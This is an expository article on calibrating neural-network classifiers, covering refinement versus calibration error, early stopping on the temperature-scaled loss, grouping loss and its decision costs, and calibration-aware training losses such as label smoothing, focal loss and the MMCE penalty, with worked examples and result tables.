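The theorem also lets one measure the two errors without bins. After one fits a corrector, the drop in loss estimates the calibration error, and the remaining loss estimates the refinement error. With limited data, the corrector has to come from a small family of functions, which limits how accurate the estimates can be.

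### Separate minima

Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tracked its calibration and refinement errors on validation data. Calibration error reached its minimum while refinement error was still falling. They left out weight decay in this run to make the effect stronger. Early stopping, the usual practice, selects the network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. In this run that epoch lay between the two minima, so the selected network had neither the lowest calibration error nor the lowest refinement error.

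The paper also derives separate minima for calibration error and refinement error in logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, where relaxing the penalty plays the role of longer training. When most features are about equally informative, calibration error reaches its minimum first, as in the image experiments. When a few good features are hidden among many poor ones, refinement error reaches its minimum first, so "refine, then calibrate" does not always mean training for longer.

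The benefit depends on the problem. In one case, the data has half as many features as training examples, and even the best possible classifier is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Choosing the penalty by refinement error and then recalibrating lowers the log loss by 2 per cent compared with choosing it by total loss. Across all the settings in the analysis, the largest reduction was 25 per cent.

### Two normal distributions and one temperature

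A corrector that never maps two different outputs to the same value leaves refinement error unchanged. The argument also depends on such a corrector being able to remove the calibration error, and Berta and colleagues describe a model in which adjusting a single temperature removes all of it.

In this model, "yes" and "no" cases are equally common. The features of each class follow a normal distribution, with mean μ for "yes" and −μ for "no", and both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ. A linear classifier with weights w computes the logit z = wᵀX and reports the probability σ(z). Its behaviour depends on two numbers:

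confidence level: s = √(wᵀΣw)

expertise: a = 2wᵀμ / s.

The confidence level is the standard deviation of the logits within each class. Expertise, written a, is the distance between the two classes' average logits, measured in those standard deviations. Multiplying all the weights by 2 doubles the confidence level but leaves expertise unchanged. The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The refinement error also depends only on expertise.

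Suppose the confidence level is 4 and expertise is 2. The logits then have a standard deviation of 4 in each class, with means of 4 for "yes" and −4 for "no". By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of "yes" at a logit of z are

[(z + 4)² − (z − 4)²] / (2 × 16) = z/2.

The classifier's log-odds are z, twice the correct value. At a logit of 4, for example, its probability is 0.98 when the true probability is 0.88. A temperature of 2 halves every logit and makes every probability correct. The error rate stays at Φ(−1), or 15.9 per cent, because halving a logit does not change its sign. The log loss falls from 0.432 to 0.356, and the entire difference of 0.076 was calibration error.

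In general, the correct temperature is the confidence level divided by expertise, and the classifier is calibrated when confidence level and expertise are equal. Training does not force them to be equal, so a network can become more expert and more overconfident at the same time.

### Stopping on the recalibrated loss

The practical rule is to fit a temperature on the validation set after every epoch, record the validation loss after scaling, and keep the model and temperature from the epoch where this loss is lowest. The same loss can also guide the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn.

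The table compares the classifier above with a hypothetical earlier epoch at which confidence and expertise were both 1.8.

| Epoch | Confidence level | Expertise | Log loss | Log loss after temperature scaling | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.402 | 0.402 | 18.4% |
| Later | 4 | 2 | 0.432 | 0.356 | 15.9% |

Ordinary early stopping would keep the earlier epoch, which has the lower raw loss. Recalibration could not improve it, because it is already calibrated. The new rule would keep the later epoch, which has a lower loss after recalibration and makes fewer errors.

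The rule adds little computation. The validation loss is a convex function of the inverse temperature, so repeatedly halving an interval finds the minimum quickly. The rule also needs no extra data if the practitioner already has a validation set for early stopping. Berta and colleagues fit and scored the temperature on the same examples, and found that this worked as well as a cross-validated version that requires more computation.

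Under this rule, the network still minimises cross-entropy, which includes both calibration and refinement error. The rule uses refinement error only to choose which version of the network to keep, so "refine" is more a principle for selecting models than a new way of training them.

### Results on images and tables

In the image experiments, Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, a network with more channels per layer, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They trained each network ten times per dataset for 300 epochs and kept 10 per cent of the training images for validation. They compared four ways of choosing which epoch's network to use, and applied temperature scaling to each chosen network. The table shows the average log loss on test images.

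| Network and dataset | Chosen by log loss | Chosen by Brier score | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by log loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.014 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
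| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

The gains were clearest on CIFAR-100, where the new rule lowered the log loss by about 3 per cent for both networks and the 95 per cent intervals are far apart. On CIFAR-10 the gains were 4 and 2 per cent, but the intervals overlap. On SVHN there was almost no difference. Accuracy rose from 94.6 to 95.1 per cent for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but did not improve on CIFAR-100 (73.2 per cent before, 73.0 after). The Brier score on CIFAR-100 barely changed, so the gain there probably comes mostly from confident mistakes, which log loss penalises much more heavily than the Brier score does. The paper suggests the ordinary Brier score as a stopping rule that needs less computation. It worked well on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but brought no gain on CIFAR-100.

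The tabular experiments used 196 datasets with between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. The models were XGBoost (boosted decision trees), a simple neural network, and RealMLP (a stronger neural network for tables). For each dataset, the team made five random splits into 64 per cent training, 16 per cent validation and 20 per cent test data. On each split, they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings and used the validation set to choose the setting, the stopping point and the temperature.

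On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, selecting by the recalibrated loss lowered the test log loss in most cases. It also tended to improve accuracy compared with selecting by ordinary log loss. Selecting by accuracy often gave a poor log loss, even after temperature scaling. On the 131 smaller datasets, the results were noisy and showed no clear advantage. The benefit became apparent at about 10,000 examples, which corresponds to a validation set of 1,600. The paper acknowledges that its rule can overfit smaller validation sets, and suggests cross-validation or penalised correctors for them.

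These experiments support a better way of choosing among conventionally trained networks. They do not compare cross-entropy with calibration-aware losses, although the paper cites a 2021 finding that altered losses improved calibration before recalibration but not after. By the argument's own standard, training with an altered loss would be worthwhile if it gave a lower loss after recalibration.

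### When one temperature is not enough

The two-class model is a favourable case for temperature scaling. If only one case in ten were a "yes" and the logits were distributed as before, the true log-odds would be z/2 − 2.2. At a logit of 4, the correct probability would be 0.45, but a temperature of 2 would still give 0.88. Berta and colleagues note that unbalanced classes need an added shift, as in Platt scaling, and that matrix scaling is the equivalent for several classes.

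A more serious problem arises when the two classes' logits have unequal spreads, which, as Berta and colleagues showed, calls for quadratic scaling. Suppose the classes are balanced again and the "yes" logits still have a standard deviation of 4, but the "no" logits have one of 2. The answer is then "yes" for 3.5 per cent of cases with a logit of −6, but for 9 per cent of cases with a logit of −10, because the wider "yes" distribution falls off more slowly at very low logits. Temperature scaling cannot correct this, nor can any other curve that always rises with the logit.

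The stopping rule has the same weakness. The loss after temperature scaling is refinement error plus whatever calibration error the temperature cannot remove. The rule may therefore select an epoch because temperature scaling corrects it well, even when another epoch has lower refinement error. A more flexible recalibration method would reduce this bias.

Richer correctors, however, can change the predicted class. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never does. With unlimited calibration data, these changes could only keep or raise accuracy, because the best corrector would give each class its true frequency and the most frequent class would be picked. But errors in a corrector fitted on limited data can lower accuracy.

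By a standard large-sample approximation, fitting m parameters on n examples adds about m/(2n) to the expected log loss when the corrector has the right form. For one temperature and 1,600 examples, this is 0.0003. For full matrix scaling with ten classes, no penalties and the same number of examples, it is about 0.03, which could cancel out the benefit of a better correction. In the tabular experiments, a dataset of 1,000 examples left 160 for validation, and fitting a single temperature on those would still add only about 0.003. The noise on small datasets therefore probably comes more from choosing among many epochs and settings than from fitting the temperature.

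Very accurate models are an exception, because the fitted temperature falls to zero if the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set. A model that is right 98 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 50 examples, and temperature scaling would then make it more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, which prevents this but also stops the method from correcting an underconfident model.

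### Grouping loss

Even perfect recalibration with unlimited data can leave individual probabilities badly wrong. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated model that assigns a group of patients a cancer risk of 0.6. Everyone in one part of the group has cancer, but only 20 per cent of the other part do. If the two parts are equally large, the average is 60 per cent and the calibration error is zero, yet the probability is wrong by 0.4 for every patient.

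The average loss from this kind of mixing is the grouping loss. It is the part of refinement error that Charpentier and Fernandes Machado trace to information the model discards, so recalibration cannot reduce it. Let Q be the true probability given everything in the input, and C the average of Q among inputs with the same score. For a proper loss with divergence d,

grouping loss = E[d(C, Q)].

When each case contributes one squared error, this is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score. In the cancer example, it is 0.4² = 0.16.

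Estimating grouping loss is hard because nobody observes Q. Perez-Lebel and colleagues sort cases into bins by score, then use a decision tree to split each bin into regions according to the network's internal features. They build the tree on one half of the data and compare the regions' outcome rates on the other half. If two regions have the same score but different outcome rates, the model has grouping loss. The method gives a lower bound on grouping loss because it misses differences within a region.

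Most of 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Isotonic regression corrected their average confidence but left the grouping loss in place. One network was still strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another afterward. On ordinary ImageNet images, the estimates showed little or no grouping loss. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on topics missing from its fine-tuning data, but none was detected on familiar topics. Because the estimates are lower bounds, these results do not prove that grouping loss is absent on familiar data.

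Because of grouping loss, individual probabilities can be untrustworthy even when calibration error is low after recalibration. This is consistent with "refine, then calibrate", which already relies on training to reduce refinement error.

### The cost of wrong probabilities in decisions

How much each error matters in practice depends on the decisions people make. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) studies yes-or-no decisions such as whether to order a biopsy. Suppose correct decisions carry no penalty, a false alarm carries a penalty of F and a missed case carries a penalty of M. The best policy is to act when the true probability is at least t = F/(F + M). If F is 1 and M is 4, the threshold is 0.2.

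The study measures how much more a policy costs than one based on the true probabilities. This excess cost, or regret, has two parts. One comes from poor calibration and the other from grouping loss. For a group of cases with the same score and a true average probability c, the calibration part is

(F + M) × |c − t| if recalibration would change the decision, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the threshold for a biopsy is 0.2 and the model predicts 0.3 for a group whose true rate is 0.1. The prediction leads to a biopsy that a calibrated model would have avoided, with an excess decision loss of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 per case. If the model predicts 0.9 and the true rate is 0.6, the calibration error is larger, but a biopsy is still the right decision, so the excess loss is zero. The paper proves that recalibrating the model's score and then applying the threshold t gives the best policy that uses only that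 score.

Grouping loss can still make that policy suboptimal. In the cancer example, suppose both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1, so the threshold is 0.5. Every patient has a calibrated score of 0.6, so the policy is to treat them all. For a patient whose true risk is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.8 with treatment and 0.2 without it. Half the patients are in this position, so the average regret is 0.3. If a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.1, so treating everyone would be right and the same grouping loss would cause no regret.

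Perez-Lebel and colleagues also derive bounds on this second part, which help when one can estimate the grouping loss V of a group but not the individual probabilities. The regret is at most

½(F + M) × (√(V + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

and, when c is at least t, it is no less than

(F + M) × max(0, V − (1 − c)(c − t)).

In the cancer example with equal costs, V is 0.16, and the bounds are 0.24 and 0.31. Grouping loss tends to be most harmful when the calibrated probability is near the threshold.

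The team tested these ideas on hate-speech detection, using six pretrained language models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. The estimated calibration regret explained 88 per cent of the variation in the benefit of isotonic regression, whereas the ECE and similar measures predicted that benefit poorly. Isotonic regression also gave better decisions than the four other recalibration methods and was at least ten times as fast. The team concludes that recalibration can improve decisions only up to a limit, after which better correctors add little.

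Fine-tuning the last layer brought larger gains than recalibration, as did stacking, which trains a second classifier on the inputs and the first model's output. The estimated grouping regret explained about half of the variation in these extra gains, while calibration measures, the Brier score and other standard measures explained at most a tenth. But stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. The models were classifying datasets that may have differed from their training data, so grouping loss may matter less for a model trained directly on the task.

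The study also tried a remedy that needs fewer resources, which replaces each score with the outcome rate among cases that have a similar score and fall in the same region of the model's internal features. It improved decisions more than ordinary recalibration did, but less than fine-tuning or stacking. This method is applied after training and still reduces grouping loss, because it uses information about the input as well as the score. The theorem's limit therefore applies only to correctors whose only input is the model's output.

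## Calibration-aware losses and the case for them

Training can change the features from which a network computes its scores, which a post-hoc method that receives only the network's outputs cannot do. Some calibration-aware methods replace cross-entropy with a loss that rewards high confidence less, without measuring calibration. Others keep an ordinary loss and add a penalty that estimates calibration error on the training examples.

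### Label smoothing

Cross-entropy keeps driving the logits apart because its target for the true class is a probability of 1. Label smoothing softens that target. With K classes and a smoothing strength of α, the target for class k becomes

tₖ = (1 − α)yₖ + α/K,

where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The network matches these targets when the true class's logit exceeds the others by ln(0.91/0.01), or 4.5. A larger gap raises the loss, so the logits stop growing.

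The label-smoothed loss is not proper. If class k occurs with frequency qₖ among identical inputs, its average target is (1 − α)qₖ + α/K, and the loss is lowest when the network predicts that value. With α = 0.1 and K = 10, the optimum is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.01 = 0.64 for a true probability of 0.7, and 0.028 for a true probability of 0.02. Label smoothing would therefore produce an underconfident network even with unlimited data. This is easy to undo by subtracting 0.01 and dividing by 0.9, which recovers the true probability.

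With limited data, overfitting raises a model's confidence, which can cancel a training loss's tendency to lower it. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) compared label smoothing with temperature scaling on three tasks, using a smoothing factor α of 0.05 for CIFAR-100 and 0.1 for the others.

| Task and network | ECE, ordinary labels | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, ordinary labels and temperature scaling |
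|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Label smoothing removed most of the calibration error without a separate correction, but a fitted temperature removed slightly more each time. In translation, label smoothing also improved output quality, but it gave a worse NLL than ordinary training at every temperature tested.

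The two errors cancel only if α suits the task. In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021) varied α for a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. Cross-entropy gave an ECE of 3.7 per cent. An α of 0.05 lowered it to 3.2 per cent, but 0.1 raised it to 6.5 per cent and 0.3 to 18.0 per cent. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point throughout, so nobody could have detected the wrong setting from accuracy alone.

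Label smoothing also changes what the network learns. Müller's team plotted the features of its last hidden layer and found that the training images of each class formed a tight cluster, about equally far from all the other classes. With ordinary labels, the clusters were broader, and an image's position reflected which other classes it resembled. To test whether losing this information matters, the team trained small "student" networks to copy larger "teachers" on handwritten digits. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate than one trained without it (0.59 against 0.67 per cent), but its student had a higher one (0.91 against 0.74 per cent).

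A post-hoc corrector also depends on the information in the logits, so this finding could apply to it too. However, the students learned from the teachers' outputs on training images, while a corrector works on new images, where the clusters spread out again. Other methods soften targets differently, including mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and the method in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026).

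### Focal loss

Focal loss leaves the labels alone and gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. If p is the probability of the true class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ ln p.

Focal loss comes from object detection, where easy background regions greatly outnumber the objects. It equals cross-entropy when its parameter γ is zero. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, proposed it as a remedy for overconfidence.

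In a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, the test NLL rose late in training, as Guo's team had found, and misclassified images accounted for the entire rise. The network was growing more certain of its wrong answers. Focal loss weakens the pressure behind this. The team showed that it multiplies cross-entropy's gradient at the last layer by

g = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p.

With γ = 3, this factor is 1.13 when p is 0.2, 0.38 when p is 0.5 and 0.004 when p is 0.9. The network therefore learns slightly faster from difficult examples and almost stops learning from easy ones before its predictions on them become extremely confident.

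Focal loss with γ = 3 had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in ten of the team's eleven combinations of network and dataset. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 17.5 to 5.1 per cent, and the error rate fell slightly, from 23.3 to 22.8 per cent. The exception was a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, where the ECE rose from 7.4 to 16.1 per cent. The best temperature for this network after training with focal loss was 0.5, a sign that the loss had made it strongly underconfident. The team's preferred version, which sets γ to 5 when p is below 0.2 and to 3 otherwise, also did worse than cross-entropy on this task.

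Focal loss is not proper either. With two classes, a true probability of 0.8 and γ = 2, the network minimizes its expected loss by giving a probability of about 0.62. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, explain why such a loss can still improve calibration. They prove that focal loss is a proper loss applied to a sharpened version of the network's output. For two classes, an output of q has sharpened odds of

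(q/(1 − q))^γ × [q − γ(1 − q) ln(1 − q)] / [(1 − q) − γq ln q].

Sharpening turns an output of 0.62 into roughly 0.8, the true probability. Training with focal loss is therefore the same as training sharpened outputs with a proper loss and then removing the sharpening step before use, which leaves a softened forecast.

The sharpening map closely resembles temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. For two classes, the best match is 1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85, which gives a temperature of 0.36 for γ = 2. For example, a probability of 0.62 has log-odds of 0.49, and dividing them by 0.36 gives about 1.35, or a probability of 0.79. The match is looser for three or four classes, with errors of up to eight percentage points when γ is large.

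This suggests a simple explanation for focal loss's success. Networks trained with cross-entropy often need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 on new data. Common values of γ correspond to a sharpening temperature of 0.4 to 0.5, so leaving out the sharpening softens the output by about as much as those networks need. The explanation assumes that networks overfit to a similar degree under both losses, but it fits the results of Mukhoti's team, whose focal-loss networks mostly needed temperatures close to 1.

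On this view, much of the improvement comes from a temperature that the practitioner chooses before training by setting γ. A temperature fitted after training could soften the predictions in the same way and adapt the amount to the data. Any lasting advantage of focal loss must come from its proper part, which weights errors differently from cross-entropy and so trains a different network. An inverse focal loss does the opposite of focal loss and gives confident examples more weight.

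### A margin for the logits

Liu and colleagues showed that label smoothing, focal loss and an explicit penalty on confident outputs all approximate a penalty on the distances between the highest logit and the others. This penalty is lowest when every distance is zero, which means the network gives all classes the same probability. Cross-entropy prevents that outcome, but the penalty keeps pulling towards it even when the network's confidence is already reasonable.

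Their alternative, margin-based label smoothing, ignores distances up to a margin m:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σₖ max(0, maxⱼ zⱼ − zₖ − m).

Suppose the logits are 12, 5 and 3 and the margin is 6. The distances from the highest logit are 0, 7 and 9, so the penalty applies only to the excesses of 1 and 3. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, whereas with no margin it would be 1.6. In a ten-class problem, the highest logit can exceed every other by 6, which gives a confidence of 0.98, without any penalty.

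The table shows the ECE for each training loss, in per cent and without recalibration. Focal loss uses γ = 3. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, and 20 Newsgroups contains messages on 20 topics.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CUB, ResNet-101 | 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.85 | 3.73 | 6.75 | 22.75 |
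| Label smoothing | 2.79 | 3.17 | 5.16 | 8.07 |
| Focal loss | 3.90 | 2.96 | 8.41 | 10.80 |
| Margin-based label smoothing | 1.16 | 1.64 | 2.78 | 5.40 |

The margin helped in every case, and accuracy was close to or better than with cross-entropy. On the bird photographs, the margin raised accuracy from cross-entropy's 73.1 per cent to 74.6, while focal loss lowered it to 72.9. The team chose the margin on validation data for most datasets but reused the Tiny-ImageNet value for the birds, where it still worked well.

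### Penalties that estimate calibration error

The losses described so far restrain confidence whether or not the network is overconfident. A more direct approach is to estimate calibration error during training and add it to the objective:

total loss = primary loss + β × calibration penalty.

The primary loss is usually cross-entropy or focal loss, and β sets the penalty's weight. Training updates the network after each minibatch of perhaps 128 examples, so the penalty has to work with that few. It also has to change smoothly with the network's weights. The ordinary ECE does not, because it jumps when a confidence crosses a bin edge or when the predicted class changes.

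The maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), from Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, avoids bins by comparing predictions in pairs. Let rᵢ be the confidence of prediction i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a minibatch of m examples,

MMCE² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) k(rᵢ, rⱼ), with k(r, r′) = exp(−|r − r′| / 0.4).

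The kernel k gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. Suppose a minibatch has two predictions with confidence 0.9, one right and one wrong. The errors are 0.1 and −0.9, the kernel is 1 for every pair, and the MMCE is 0.4, which is the gap between the confidence of 0.9 and the accuracy of 0.5. Training treats correctness as fixed, so the gradient passes only through the confidences. About 100 examples are enough for a useful estimate.

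With unlimited data, the MMCE is zero only if the confidence is calibrated. But the version that worked best in the experiments lacks this property. Because networks make fewer mistakes on training data than on new data, Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain gave correct and incorrect predictions equal total weight. If every prediction has confidence r, this weighted penalty equals |2r − 1|, which is lowest at r = 0.5 whatever the accuracy. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the original penalty lowered the ECE from 4.3 to 3.2 per cent, and the weighted one to 1.2 per cent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discouraging confidence in general, as with label smoothing and focal loss.

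The soft-binned ECE keeps the bins but blurs their edges. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, divide each prediction among all the bins, giving bin j the share

uⱼ(c) = exp(−(c − ξⱼ)²/T) / Σᵢ exp(−(c − ξᵢ)²/T),

where c is the confidence, ξⱼ is the centre of the bin and T controls the amount of blurring. With ten equal bins and T = 0.01, a prediction with confidence 0.88 belongs 53 per cent to the bin centred on 0.85, 36 per cent to the one centred on 0.95 and 11 per cent to the one centred on 0.75. With T = 0.0001, it belongs almost entirely to the first. The penalty then compares confidence with accuracy in each bin, using these shares as weights.

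The gradient of the soft-binned ECE passes through the confidences and the shares but still treats correctness as fixed. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) also smooths correctness and approximates the ordinary ECE more closely. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that this version produces models that are better calibrated by ECE. With either version, a minibatch of 128 predictions spread over 15 bins leaves fewer than nine per bin on average, so chance gaps between confidence and accuracy will make the penalty positive even for a calibrated network.

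Accuracy versus uncertainty calibration (AvUC) has a different aim. It sorts predictions into four groups, according to whether they are accurate or inaccurate and certain or uncertain. A prediction counts as certain if its entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, falls below a threshold. The loss is

log(1 + (n_AU + n_IC) / (n_AC + n_IU)),

where n_IC, for example, is the number of inaccurate but certain predictions. Suppose a minibatch of 100 contains 70 accurate and certain predictions, 10 accurate and uncertain, 12 inaccurate and certain, and 8 inaccurate and uncertain. The loss is log(1 + 22/78) = 0.25. If ten of the confident mistakes became uncertain, it would fall to 0.13.

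The original method weighted the counts by confidence and entropy to make them differentiable. Karandikar's team found that this backfired in ordinary networks, apparently because raising the confidence of a wrong prediction reduced its contribution to n_IC. Their soft AvUC removes confidence from the formula and replaces the entropy threshold with a smooth curve. The gradient then passes only through the entropy, so training lowers the loss by making wrong predictions less certain and right ones more certain.

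The multi-class difference in confidence and accuracy (MDCA) is the simplest of these penalties. Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, compare the average probability that the network gives each class with that class's share of the minibatch:

MDCA = (1/K) Σₖ |average probability of class k − share of examples in class k|.

The labels fix each class's share of the minibatch, so the gradient passes only through the predicted probabilities, including all K of them rather than just the confidence. The formula needs neither explicit bins nor the predicted class, but in effect it uses a single bin per class, so errors cancel easily. If a minibatch holds 64 cats and 64 dogs and the network labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat" with complete certainty, MDCA is zero. The estimate is also noisy when there are many classes. With 100 equally common classes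 and 128 examples, each class appears 1.3 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1.

None of these penalties can train a classifier alone, so the primary loss is needed to make the network tell the classes apart. On average over large samples, a constant forecast of the class frequencies brings the MMCE, the soft-binned ECE and MDCA to zero. AvUC can also be low for a useless classifier. If a network spreads its probability almost evenly over ten classes and is right 10 per cent of the time, a minibatch of 100 has 10 accurate and 90 inaccurate predictions, all uncertain. The loss is log(1 + 10/90) = 0.11, lower than in either of the previous examples.

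Most of these penalties measure calibration for the top class or for each class separately. Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, developed a differentiable estimator for the stronger definition of calibration, which covers the whole probability vector.

### The argument for correcting the network itself

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues object that post-hoc recalibration needs held-out data and has very few parameters for correcting the network. A network has millions of weights, so a training loss that adjusts them can in principle lower confidence on one image or pixel without changing it on another. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report an ECE of 0.72 per cent on CIFAR-100 with their MDCA loss, compared with 1.90 per cent for the best earlier method, and describe their results as on par with post-hoc recalibration.

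The saving in data is smaller than it seems. Hebbalaguppe's team used a validation set to choose the weight β, as other researchers do to choose α, γ or the margin. Anyone with that set could also fit a temperature on it. A practitioner can do without held-out data only by reusing settings from an earlier task, and the results for label smoothing and film reviews show how poorly this can work.

A second complaint is that temperature scaling lowers the confidence of correct predictions along with that of wrong ones. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain counted the test predictions with confidence above 0.99, since a hospital might let only those skip a doctor's review. For a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, 89 per cent of predictions were above 0.99, but only 97.7 per cent of those were right. After temperature scaling, 40 per cent of predictions were above 0.99, with an accuracy of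 99.6 per cent. The network trained with MMCE had 72 per cent above 0.99, with an accuracy of 99.7 per cent.

This is a practical advantage over a single temperature. It does not show that the MMCE network separates right from wrong predictions better, because the recalibrated network may have given many reliable predictions confidences just below 0.99, which a more flexible corrector could have raised. Marx, Zalouk and Ermon (2023), in *Calibration by Distribution Matching*, also warn that recalibration can make forecasts less sharp, meaning less decisive. Binning does this by merging predictions, while temperature scaling leaves refinement error unchanged.

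The argument from the network's features is stronger in principle, because further training can reduce grouping loss. Suppose half of a set of photographs are clear and half are blurred, and a network has a confidence of 0.9 on all of them but is right on 98 per cent of the clear ones and 82 per cent of the blurred ones. Further training could teach the network to distinguish clear photographs from blurred ones.

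But a calibration penalty would not provide the incentive. The MMCE and the soft-binned ECE depend only on confidence and correctness, and both are already zero here apart from sampling noise. Cross-entropy does reward the separation, so the penalty could help only indirectly, for instance by reducing overfitting. AvUC is a partial exception, because it rewards a network for being more certain when it is right.

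*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) addresses this gap with RefCal, a training method that targets refinement, calibration and accuracy together. The paper proves that a supervised contrastive loss, which draws examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, is an upper bound on its refinement loss. Lowering the contrastive loss therefore lowers this bound, but not necessarily the refinement loss itself. On standard benchmarks, RefCal performed about as well as the leading methods or better.

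### Soft calibration losses on familiar data

Karandikar and colleagues provide some of the most impressive results for calibration-aware training. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, combining several primary losses with several penalties. The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent, for some of these combinations. Here the ECE is the root-mean-square gap in bins with equal numbers of predictions, so its figures are not directly comparable with those above.

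| Dataset and training loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: cross-entropy | 78.7 | 9.10 | 5.36 |
| CIFAR-100: cross-entropy + MMCE | 77.2 | 4.77 | 4.06 |
| CIFAR-100: focal loss | 78.3 | 4.66 | 6.47 |
| CIFAR-100: focal loss + soft AvUC | 78.1 | 1.57 | 4.15 |
| CIFAR-10: cross-entropy | 95.5 | 5.59 | 1.95 |
| CIFAR-10: cross-entropy + MMCE | 95.0 | 1.55 | 1.09 |
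| CIFAR-10: focal loss + soft-binned ECE | 95.1 | 1.19 | 2.08 |
| ImageNet: cross-entropy | 75.8 | 3.81 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet: cross-entropy + soft AvUC | 75.6 | 2.26 | 2.02 |

On CIFAR-100, focal loss with soft AvUC reduced ECE by 82 per cent compared with cross-entropy, while accuracy fell by 0.7 per cent in relative terms. Its ECE was also 70 per cent lower than that of the cross-entropy network after temperature scaling. This is direct evidence that a training loss alone can achieve lower ECE than the standard post-hoc method.

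The advantage varies widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the best trained network had an ECE of 1.19 per cent, compared with 1.95 per cent for the recalibrated baseline. On ImageNet, the largest of the three datasets, soft AvUC without recalibration did slightly worse than recalibrated cross-entropy.

The comparison also favours the trained losses in two ways. First, for each loss, the team reported the runs with the lowest ECE among those within 1 per cent of the best accuracy, so losses with more settings to tune had more chances to do well. Second, the team chose the temperature to minimize NLL, but the table reports ECE. Minimizing NLL can raise ECE, as temperature scaling did for the focal-loss networks on CIFAR-100. When the team chose the temperature by soft-binned ECE instead, the results were consistently better than with ordinary temperature scaling. The table does not include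 the Brier score or NLL, so it does not show whether the probabilities improved overall. Karandikar's team also sees an advantage for calibration-aware training when the test data shift.

### When the training data look perfectly calibrated

Penalties that estimate calibration error can miss overconfidence, because a network that is overconfident on new data can look well calibrated on its training data. If the network classifies every training image correctly with a confidence of 0.999, the penalty is almost zero, and only raising the confidence further would reduce it. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain acknowledge that MMCE cannot prevent overfitting once training accuracy reaches 100 per cent.

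Penalties on confident mistakes have the same weakness because they act only on training errors, but they can still help where such errors remain. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) cites a study of heart scans in which such a penalty lowered ECE by 17 to 22 per cent and slightly improved accuracy.

One remedy is a primary loss that stops the network from becoming so confident, such as focal loss. On CIFAR-100, focal loss left the network underconfident on test images. Adding soft AvUC or the soft-binned ECE then brought confidence closer to accuracy, which helps explain why these combinations did so well.

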